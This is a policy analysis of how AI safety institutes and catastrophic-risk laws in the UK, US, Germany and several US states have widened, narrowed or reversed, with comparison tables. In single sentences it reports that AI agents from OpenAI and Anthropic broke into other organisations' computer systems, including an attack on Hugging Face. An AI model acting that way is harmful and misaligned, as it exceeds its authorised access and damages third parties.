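
The British institute still depends on the goodwill of companies and the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from seeing frontier models. By October 2026 the institute was testing them again, starting with models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it had no legal means of ending the ban on its own.

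Some politicians want to change this. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to a cybersecurity bill to address statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a Commons committee wants a much stronger law, with a regulator that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit releases and suspend services. The committee wants this regulator to be separate from the institute, which would continue to supply technical evidence. Narayan's October plans stopped well short of that. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

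The committee's proposal fits Volokh's account of slippery slopes better than Ball's. The institute has given Britain a group of experts who can judge AI models, which makes a licensing regulator cheaper to set up and easier to imagine, much as the first street cameras made face recognition cheaper. The institute has not used its position to seize control of schools or law firms.

Britain is also a test of the reply to Ball. It already had an institute with a narrow mandate when the scandals of 2026 broke, and MPs asked for sweeping powers anyway. But those scandals involved the danger the institute had been studying, so demanding stronger law was more reasonable than it would have been after a teacher's crime. Parliament hasn't passed the committee's proposals, and we don't know what MPs would have demanded if the institute had never existed.

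### The United States

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), its job was to define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed in NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

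MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented this as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move from reducing long-term risks to winning a race. Carvao's reading fits CAISI's new tasks better. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which narrowed its safety work. He also told it to assess rival countries' AI and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

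CAISI soon took up one of these new subjects. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured their performance, their security and how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The American institute began to examine models' political statements in the same year that a British minister removed free speech from his institute's work. This is mission creep but not a precautionary ratchet, because neither new task required American developers to do anything more. The AI industry itself was most likely to benefit.

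In 2026 the White House sidelined CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Burns's successor stepped down after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). President Trump also ordered a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models that June, but he put other agencies in charge and had them only consult NIST, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

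CAISI's budget hasn't grown either. It is $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress may increase it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. At a hearing in July, he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent. Ball predicted that legislators would reward an agency for taking on their other causes, but Obernolte wants to increase CAISI's funding for its original work.

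### The institutes compared

AI safety institutes generally can't compel anyone to do anything. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which has new enforcement powers. The European Commission set it up in early 2024 with a mandate that also includes supporting European AI research and industry.

| | UK institute | US institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at founding | Test advanced models, research safety, share information | Define risks, test models, write guidance | Prepare to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI, support research and industry |
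| Dropped since | Focus on bias | Emphasis on risks beyond demonstrable security threats | None of its main tasks |
| Added since | Fraud, child abuse images, planning for AI incidents | Assessing rivals' AI, resisting foreign regulation | Active enforcement, as the AI Act always intended |
| Legal power over companies | None | None | Can demand information, test models, order recalls and impose fines |
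| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | About 125 in 2025 |
| Budget | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in October 2026 | $10 million in 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |

Other countries' institutes provide less evidence because they are newer or began with a broad range of subjects. Canada launched one in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. India announced one in January 2025 whose subjects included bias and deepfakes from the start, so work on either would not count as mission creep.

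The British and American institutes most clearly took on new subjects in 2025, before the serious incidents of 2026. Since then, the British institute has mostly received more money and more work on dangers it was already studying. This fits Ball's prediction that an agency will move into other subjects when its main risk is causing few incidents. But two institutes are a small sample, and in both cases politicians announced the new subjects, not the institutes' own officials. Elections explain the timing at least as well, since both changes came within a year of a new government taking office.

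The record contains no sign that teachers, doctors or lawyers, the other culprits Ball named, have persuaded either institute to investigate the AI products that compete with them. But Ball was looking 10 to 20 years ahead, and the institutes are three years old. Interest groups also have little reason to lobby an institute that can't order a company to do anything.

### The German dispute

Germany is already debating mission creep, before its institute is fully set up. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute, according to a report by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). The institute is "virtual" for now, drawing on staff at the national cybersecurity office and at the Federal Network Agency, which helps enforce the EU AI Act in Germany.

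The government hasn't settled what the institute will study. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the current arrangement also covers safety. A junior minister has since suggested a broader scope. Several proposals would add biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, as in Britain. LawAI thinks the institute should also be able to examine specialised models, such as those that could help design a dangerous virus, but warns that too broad a definition of advanced AI could give the institute more work than it can handle. Industry associations want a clearly limited research mandate and say other authorities already deal with labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics.

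Developers don't have to show the institute their unreleased models, and they may refuse now if they think it could later change from a scientific partner into a regulator, even if it never does. The current arrangement also discourages sharing, because if a company confided a weakness to the institute, the Federal Network Agency might use the information to ask the European Commission to take action against that company. LawAI therefore suggests that the institute could give regulators only general findings that don't identify a developer.

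That safeguard could keep the institute's work narrow, but it would also keep useful warnings from the officials who could act on them. If the institute found that a particular model was unusually good at designing pathogens, the regulator might learn only that some models were. Proposals for its budget run from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, and much of that would be wasted if developers withheld their best models. An institute that relies on voluntary access therefore has a strong reason not to expand into regulation. It would lose that reason if legislators gave it the power to demand access, as some British politicians now want.

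## Whether catastrophic-risk bills pick up other causes

Legislators can widen a safety law before it has an agency to enforce it, by adding clauses on other subjects while they bargain. European negotiators, for example, added a copyright duty to the AI Act. Opponents of American catastrophic-risk bills fear that a bill about bioweapons and cyberattacks could likewise expand to cover bias, jobs or children's use of chatbots.

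Legislators made major changes to four state bills on catastrophic AI risk, but they didn't add provisions on bias, copyright, labour, or consumer or child protection to any of them. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, California's SB 1047, in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and rewrote it early in 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

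### How to sort the provisions

That result depends on how we classify each provision. A simple rule is to sort provisions by the problem they address, using six categories: catastrophic harm, bias, copyright, consumer or child protection, labour, and public investment. Fines, definitions and reporting forms go in the same category as the duty they support. A bill has picked up a cause only if that cause was missing from its first version on advanced AI. A tougher duty on the same danger counts as greater stringency, not wider scope.

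The first version of an AI bill isn't always the earliest text filed under its number. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to an Illinois loan law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen proposed replacing its entire text with an AI bill. The comparison has to start with that proposal, because starting earlier would count the switch from loans to AI as scope creep.

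Whistleblower protection is hard to classify, but in these bills it belongs under catastrophic harm because its purpose is to reveal hidden dangers. It resembles labour law, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added it to the state's Labor Code. However, the bills protect only certain disclosures, and an engineer's complaint about unpaid overtime is not one of them. In Illinois, for example, a covered employee must have reason to believe that the developer has broken this particular law or is creating a specific danger through catastrophic risk.

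CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, is harder to classify. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the first version of SB 1047, gave it two purposes, research into the safe use of large models and "fostering equitable innovation". The planners also had to consider whether it would help keep technology workers in public service. That goes well beyond preventing catastrophes, so CalCompute counts as public investment. But it was in SB 1047 from the start, and it placed no duty on any developer. It could still have helped win votes from members who cared more about universities and startups than about bioweapons.

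The first version of SB 1047 also contained a consumer and competition provision unrelated to catastrophe. It would have required developers selling access to a covered model, and companies renting out large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct in setting them. Critics who say that catastrophic-risk bills carry other causes could fairly cite this provision, but only as something the bill's author included from the start.

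| Category | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Main subject | Whistleblowing at first, developers' safety duties added later | Main subject | Main subject |
| Bias | None | None | None | None |
| Copyright | None | None | None | None |
| Consumer or child protection | Published prices, in the first version | None | None | None |
| Labour | None | None | None | None |
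| Public investment | CalCompute, from the start | CalCompute, from the start | None | None |

Classifying whistleblower protection as labour law would change one row of this table but not the conclusion, because legislators in California and Illinois included the protection from the start and legislators in New York removed it.

### How the definition of catastrophe narrowed

Legislators tightened the definition of catastrophe in these laws, although loosening it would have widened the laws without adding a new subject. SB 1047's original definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks or crimes by an AI model that caused at least $500 million of damage. It also included "other threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity, a catch-all that an ambitious official could have used to expand the law's scope considerably.

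The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no catch-all. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a listed crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count. The AI bill began with the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which has the same definition word for word.

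The range of companies covered also shrank. The first version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that performed about as well. As training became more efficient, a startup that spent a few million dollars to match a 2024 model might have fallen under the law. Legislators later removed that risk by adding the $100 million cost threshold. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's requirement that operators of large computing clusters check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

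The later laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of AI startups, warned that more companies will cross this threshold as the industry grows. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes him as saying that $500 million is "actually not that much money" in AI. He is probably right that more companies will be covered, but that would happen without any change to the rule, and legislators could raise the threshold.

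### What bargaining removed and what it added

Stringency has a messier history, because negotiators cut some duties and strengthened others.

As introduced, SB 1047 required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. If it could, it was exempt from most of the duties but had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't, it had to be able to shut the model down, write a detailed safety protocol and certify compliance every year. The Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certificates, issued standards, charged fees and advised the governor on AI emergencies. It could also have added its own criteria for safety protocols, the kind of open-ended power that worried Ball.

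An Assembly committee then proposed amendments to strengthen the bill. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, the amendments would remove the early exemption, require outside audits from 2028, let the Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, reversed part of this on 15 August. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill, records that he removed the Division after advice from the AI industry. He also dropped the perjury penalty and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. But he kept the Board, and the bill that reached Newsom still let officials change the threshold for covered models.

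The version of SB 53 that first passed the Senate contained only the two hard cases, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Assembly members later added the duties on developers (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). An opponent who had looked only at the early version would have badly underestimated the final law. However, the additions followed a report by experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, and they were much milder than that bill. According to a California Legislature analysis, negotiators also made late concessions, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and letting developers keep their risk assessments of internal models confidential.

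Maximum fines are much lower under SB 53 than under the first version of SB 1047. Suppose a developer spent $500 million on a model, not counting labour. The first version of SB 1047 would have let a court fine it up to 10 percent of that, or $50 million, for a first violation and up to $150 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

New York's law became milder after the governor signed it. Legislators had already dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection from earlier drafts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, a common practice in New York. The amending law repealed the entire new article and replaced it (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026)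 reports that much of the replacement came from California's law. The replacement lowered fines and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

But the amendments also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay towards the cost of oversight. New York thus traded strict duties in the law itself for delegated power. A believer in the ratchet should dislike that trade, because the office can change the rules without a new statute. The law doesn't take effect until January 2027, so nobody knows how the office will use its power.

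| Bill | Eased or removed | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Frontier Model Division, perjury penalty, coverage of cheaper models | Outside audits, end of the early exemption |
| SB 53 | Maximum fine, protection for contractors, publication of some risk assessments | Safety plans, transparency reports, incident reports |
| RAISE Act | Audits, whistleblower protection, release ban, fines | State office with rulemaking power, disclosure statements, fees |
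| SB 315 | Start dates for safety plans and audits, officials' access to full audit reports | Standards for auditors, disclosure statements, fees |

Bargaining removed many of the harshest provisions but also added some new mechanisms, so the removal of the Frontier Model Division is not representative of the changes overall. The clearest pattern across the four bills is that SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes SB 1047 as the stricter version.

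### The Illinois audits

SB 315 is the best evidence for a ratchet among the four. It made Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Legislators modelled the rest of the law largely on California's and New York's. Kudon complained that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework in this first year.

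The audit requirement is stricter than SB 53 but covers the same subject. An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework and the law's other transparency rules. The audit doesn't cover bias or copied books. California legislators had put audits into SB 1047 two years earlier, and New York legislators had also considered them.

It is arguable whether the change was a response to new danger. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI regulation, testified that by May 2026 three leading developers had reported that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. A rule that becomes stricter as the companies it covers become more capable, with the consent of two of the largest, is weak evidence of a ratchet. It may be better evidence that large companies can bear costs that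 would hurt smaller rivals, although the revenue threshold exempts most of those rivals.

A reasonable objection made SB 315 longer and stricter in the ten days between its first and last versions. Senate Republican leader John Curran complained in committee that nothing would stop a developer from hiring his next-door neighbour as its auditor. The first version required only that audits follow "best practices". The final version requires auditors to have experience in AI safety and no financial interest in the developer, and it bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result.

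Developers also won concessions. Negotiators delayed the audits from January 2027 to January 2028. State officials could have requested a nearly unredacted audit report under the first version, but the final one lets developers redact trade secrets and material that might compromise security. The Senate passed the final version by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

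One clause will make the Illinois law easier to tighten than to loosen. The clause lets a developer comply by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard is at least roughly as strict and includes outside audits. If Congress passed weaker rules without overriding state law, the Illinois requirements would still apply.

Edly-Allen told reporters that the package "is not one and done", which sounds like what the accelerationists predicted. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the University of Pennsylvania, had the opposite worry, that modest standards might get locked in as the long-term norm. Most of the law's duties are not yet in force, so it is too early to tell which will happen.

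### Newsom's objection that SB 1047 was too narrow

The strongest pressure to widen a catastrophic-risk bill came from Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and "could give the public a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

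A bill that met Newsom's objections to SB 1047 would have looked more like the EU AI Act. It would have covered hospitals, employers and banks, and provisions on bias would have been hard to leave out. Newsom also thought SB 1047 imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, so he was asking for a law with a wider scope but looser rules for harmless uses.

Wiener instead kept SB 53 focused on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and Newsom signed it. In his signing statement, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This suggests that stringency mattered more to him than he had admitted, or that his experts had changed his mind. Either way, he could have made a broader law a condition of his signature, but he accepted a narrow one.

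### Other causes in separate bills

Legislators still pursue the other causes, but mostly in separate bills. The clearest example is Illinois, where Senate Democrats announced SB 315 together with seven other bills (Schweikert, 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*).

| Bill | Subject | Category |
|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm |
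| SB 316 | Chatbots and self-harm | Consumer or child protection |
| SB 317 | Customer-service chatbots | Consumer or child protection |
| SB 318 | Bots that buy event tickets | Consumer or child protection |
| SB 340 | Personal data | Consumer or child protection |
| SB 343 | Software that coordinates rents | Consumer or child protection |
| SB 415 | Facial recognition in schools | Consumer or child protection |
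| SB 416 | AI grading and classroom use | Consumer or child protection |

Illinois legislators also had the option of covering catastrophic risk and child safety in a single bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, introduced by Representative Daniel Didech. It would have applied to chatbot companies with as little as $25 million in revenue, a twentieth of the threshold for frontier developers, if their chatbots had at least a million monthly users. It would also have banned the use or release of frontier models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risk, and let the attorney general update the thresholds by rule. Didech later became the chief House sponsor of SB 315, which has neither the child-safety duties nor the ban.

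A narrow bill on mass-casualty risks can attract people who agree on little else about AI, which may explain why separate bills appealed to legislators. SB 315 passed its Senate committee unanimously, while the committee split along party lines on the bills on personal data and rents. If Edly-Allen had added those two subjects to SB 315, she would have risked losing the Republicans and AI companies that supported it.

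Two California bills on checking AI systems fit the same pattern. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. It covered ordinary injuries as well as extreme risks, so it belongs partly under catastrophic harm and partly under consumer protection. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state, whatever kind of harm they were looking for. It fits best under consumer protection because it mainly helps people who rely on audits. Both bills are broader than SB 53, but legislators proposed them separately rather than as additions to it.

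Connecticut is the main exception. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* describes the state's SB 5 as a compromise after three years of debate. The bill combines duties for frontier developers with rules on automated employment decisions and AI companions, plus measures to promote innovation. But Connecticut legislators were trying to pass a general AI law before any state had a frontier law. They added catastrophic-risk provisions to a broad bill, which is the reverse of the process the ratchet claim describes.

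Illinois senators introduced SB 315 and the seven other bills in the package at once, after nearly eleven hours of hearings on dozens of AI proposals. This timing makes it unlikely that one political movement used SB 315 to open the way for the rest, which would have justified opponents in treating the package as a single threat. Complying with all eight could still be a burden for a company, even though each is short. In California, other causes made progress in 2024 even though the catastrophic-risk bill, SB 1047, failed. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes, in the same month that he vetoed it.

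Separate bills also give opponents more chances to win. Each bill needs its own majority and signature, and legislators can later repeal a rule on ticket bots without reopening the law on bioweapons.

### Bundling in Congress

Congress has stronger reasons to combine subjects in one bill. It passes few technology laws, so members with a favourite proposal try to attach it to any bill that might succeed. Congress also lacks the rule in California and Illinois that limits a bill to one subject, though courts often read that rule generously.

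The federal bill closest to SB 1047, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is fairly narrow. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day, which is stricter than any of the state laws. But the bill's definition of the "adverse AI incidents" that the programme would study covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, as well as loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure. A future official could use that clause to investigate layoffs, which makes it a better example of built-in scope creep than anything in the four state bills.

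Hawley and Blumenthal put their other AI causes in separate bills. They had proposed one on copyright and personal data two months earlier, and they introduced one on chatbots for children the following month.

Senator Marsha Blackburn took the opposite approach in the broad draft she published in March 2026. It covers children's safety online, the use of copyrighted works to train AI, performers' voices and likenesses, reports on jobs lost to AI, and political bias, along with duties on catastrophic risk. It would also displace some state AI laws. Its provisions fall into almost every category of the sorting rule. But Blackburn designed it as a general settlement rather than expanding a catastrophic-risk bill, and several of its parts had already appeared as separate bills.

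Blackburn's draft combines new restrictions with preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, a combination with a precedent. In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz sought a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. To win Blackburn's support, he agreed to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety online and on the use of people's names and likenesses. She withdrew from the deal within days, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

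In that case, a bill meant to reduce regulation picked up other causes. Blackburn represents Tennessee, where the music industry is powerful, and could demand protection for singers because Cruz needed her vote. The exemptions would have created no new federal duties, but her own later draft would. A bill to override state AI laws needs a broad coalition in Congress, and the members who complete it may ask for the same rules on children and copyright that legislators kept out of SB 53 and SB 315. Accelerationists who want such a bill may then have to choose between accepting those rules and losing the votes they need.

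## How US AI policy expanded and reversed

Since 2023 the federal government has made most of its AI policy through executive orders, agency rules and voluntary agreements, none of which needed a new act of Congress. These measures are a good test of the claim that officials rarely reverse precautionary rules, because there have been several reversals and attempted reversals in three years. The table also includes Colorado's AI act, a state statute, and one company's policy.

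| Date | Event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Tighter |
| 17 May 2024 | Colorado enacts its AI act | Tighter |
| 15 January 2025 | Commerce Department issues the diffusion rule on AI chips | Tighter |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Order 14110 | Looser |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce stops enforcing the diffusion rule | Looser |
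| August 2025 | Colorado postpones its act | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | Commerce eases chip licensing for China | Looser |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Looser |
| 14 May 2026 | Colorado replaces its act with a narrower one | Looser |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 on testing models before release | Tighter, but voluntary |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Tighter, but voluntary |
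| 19 November 2026 | Commerce repeals most of the diffusion rule and adds new chip controls | Both |

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order was much broader than the state bills on catastrophic risk. The purpose section of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists fraud, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and weaker competition alongside risks to national security. The order directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to Harris and Jaikaran's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024).

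Most of these were instructions to agencies. The main duty on companies was to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The order was broad from the start, so its breadth wasn't scope creep. Biden didn't need votes to issue it, unlike a state senator, who may lose them by adding bias or labour rules to a bill on bioweapons. But the breadth may have worked against people worried about catastrophes. When Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, he ended the reporting duty for the most powerful models along with the measures on workers and discrimination.

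Revoking an order doesn't undo the guidance, hiring and agreements that followed from it, so three days later the White House (2025) ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Some of it survived, including the AI safety institute, which the administration renamed and redirected. Higgs would predict this partial retreat. But the orders and accord of 2026 did not restore the reporting duty, which was the revoked order's strictest requirement for developers.

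### The diffusion rule

The Commerce Department issued its diffusion rule five days before Biden left office. It divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while rivals such as China could not buy them. According to Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, a company in a middle-tier country could import about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year, and larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a national cap. Companies also needed a licence to send the most advanced closed models abroad.

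Ball traced the diffusion rule back through its predecessors and called the sequence "a case study in how rules beget more rules". In October 2022 Commerce restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold China chips that were just as powerful but exchanged data more slowly. Commerce closed that loophole in 2023. Chinese companies could still order chips through other countries or rent computing power in Southeast Asia, so Commerce wrote the diffusion rule.

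If people can get around a control, officials have to extend it or admit that it has failed, so this kind of ratchet can operate without a disaster or an official who fears blame. Extending a control to stop the same buyers from using another route makes it stricter. Ball thought this rule went further, turning a policy against Chinese military use of AI into one for managing the spread of AI worldwide. The change took less than 30 months, and Congress never voted on it.

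He doubted that Trump could easily undo the rule, because it fixed real gaps in older rules. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was withdrawing the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security also promised to strengthen chip controls in other ways.

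The formal repeal took another eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year after the announcement, so anyone counting the regulations on the books would have missed the reversal.

Commerce meanwhile loosened some chip export controls and considered new ones. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie. The next month it drafted a replacement for the diffusion rule. The draft might have required countries wanting 200,000 chips or more to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on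 AI chip exports* reports that Commerce dropped the draft in March.

Commerce finally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, but added new controls in the same document. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. They also need one if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power (roughly 750 H100s, going by Ball's figures) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

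Ball had predicted in January 2025 that fixing the diffusion rule's problems would soon require more rules. One gap he described was the renting of computing power in Southeast Asia, and an administration that called the rule burdensome later tried to close that same gap. Chip controls are therefore the best American evidence of a ratchet in AI policy. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend towards wider controls since 2022, although "in fits and starts".

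Even here the ratchet is incomplete, because the new rule leaves out many countries, such as Poland, to which the diffusion rule would have capped chip exports. Chip controls also target a foreign rival, so they are weaker evidence about safety duties for American developers.

### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators tried and failed to amend the act in their regular 2025 session. That August they agreed only to postpone its start from February to June 2026.

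Pressure on the act then grew. xAI challenged it in court, the federal government opposed state AI laws, and Colorado's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce the act while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the EU's decision to delay its own law and says a bipartisan committee recommended the changes. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the original would have taken effect.

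| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | February 2026, then June 2026, then never | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Yearly impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Disclosure and record-keeping | Yes | Yes |

ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the new law still allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law also gives people a right to meaningful human review when an automated decision goes against them. DLA Piper (2026) judged its rules on automated decisions broader than comparable ones in other states. Colorado therefore hasn't returned to where it was before 2024, when it had no such law.

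Legislators replaced the 2024 act because of the cost of complying and the threat from Washington. Nobody had shown that biased hiring software was less of a problem than they had believed when they passed it. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both acts, so it was harder to accuse the replacement's supporters of not caring about discrimination.

### The White House reconsiders

In early May 2026, journalists reported that Trump was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identified the catalyst as Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The reports revived talk of an "FDA for AI".

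The plan quickly became milder. An early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, reported that some industry officials wanted 14 days. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Trump cancelled the signing in late May, after technology executives had gathered at the White House.

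The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks for up to 30 days and lets companies refuse. One clause prohibits using the order's section on model releases to justify a compulsory licence.

That clause doesn't bind Congress or stop a president from signing a different order. Ropes & Gray (2026) argued that the order, though voluntary, builds "significant institutional architecture". The National Security Agency runs secret tests to decide which models the order covers, and the government has a set period to examine them. As with Volokh's street cameras, paying for tests and staff now would make a compulsory review cheaper later. Officials finished the details in August. A month later they hadn't published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders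 couldn't tell how much the government was asking of developers.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign. Each company promised four things:

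- controls to monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard way of testing. According to the accord's text, it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

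Since then the administration has made the accord more specific without making it binding. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, they are to adopt minimum standards for their controls and aim to hold the first board review.

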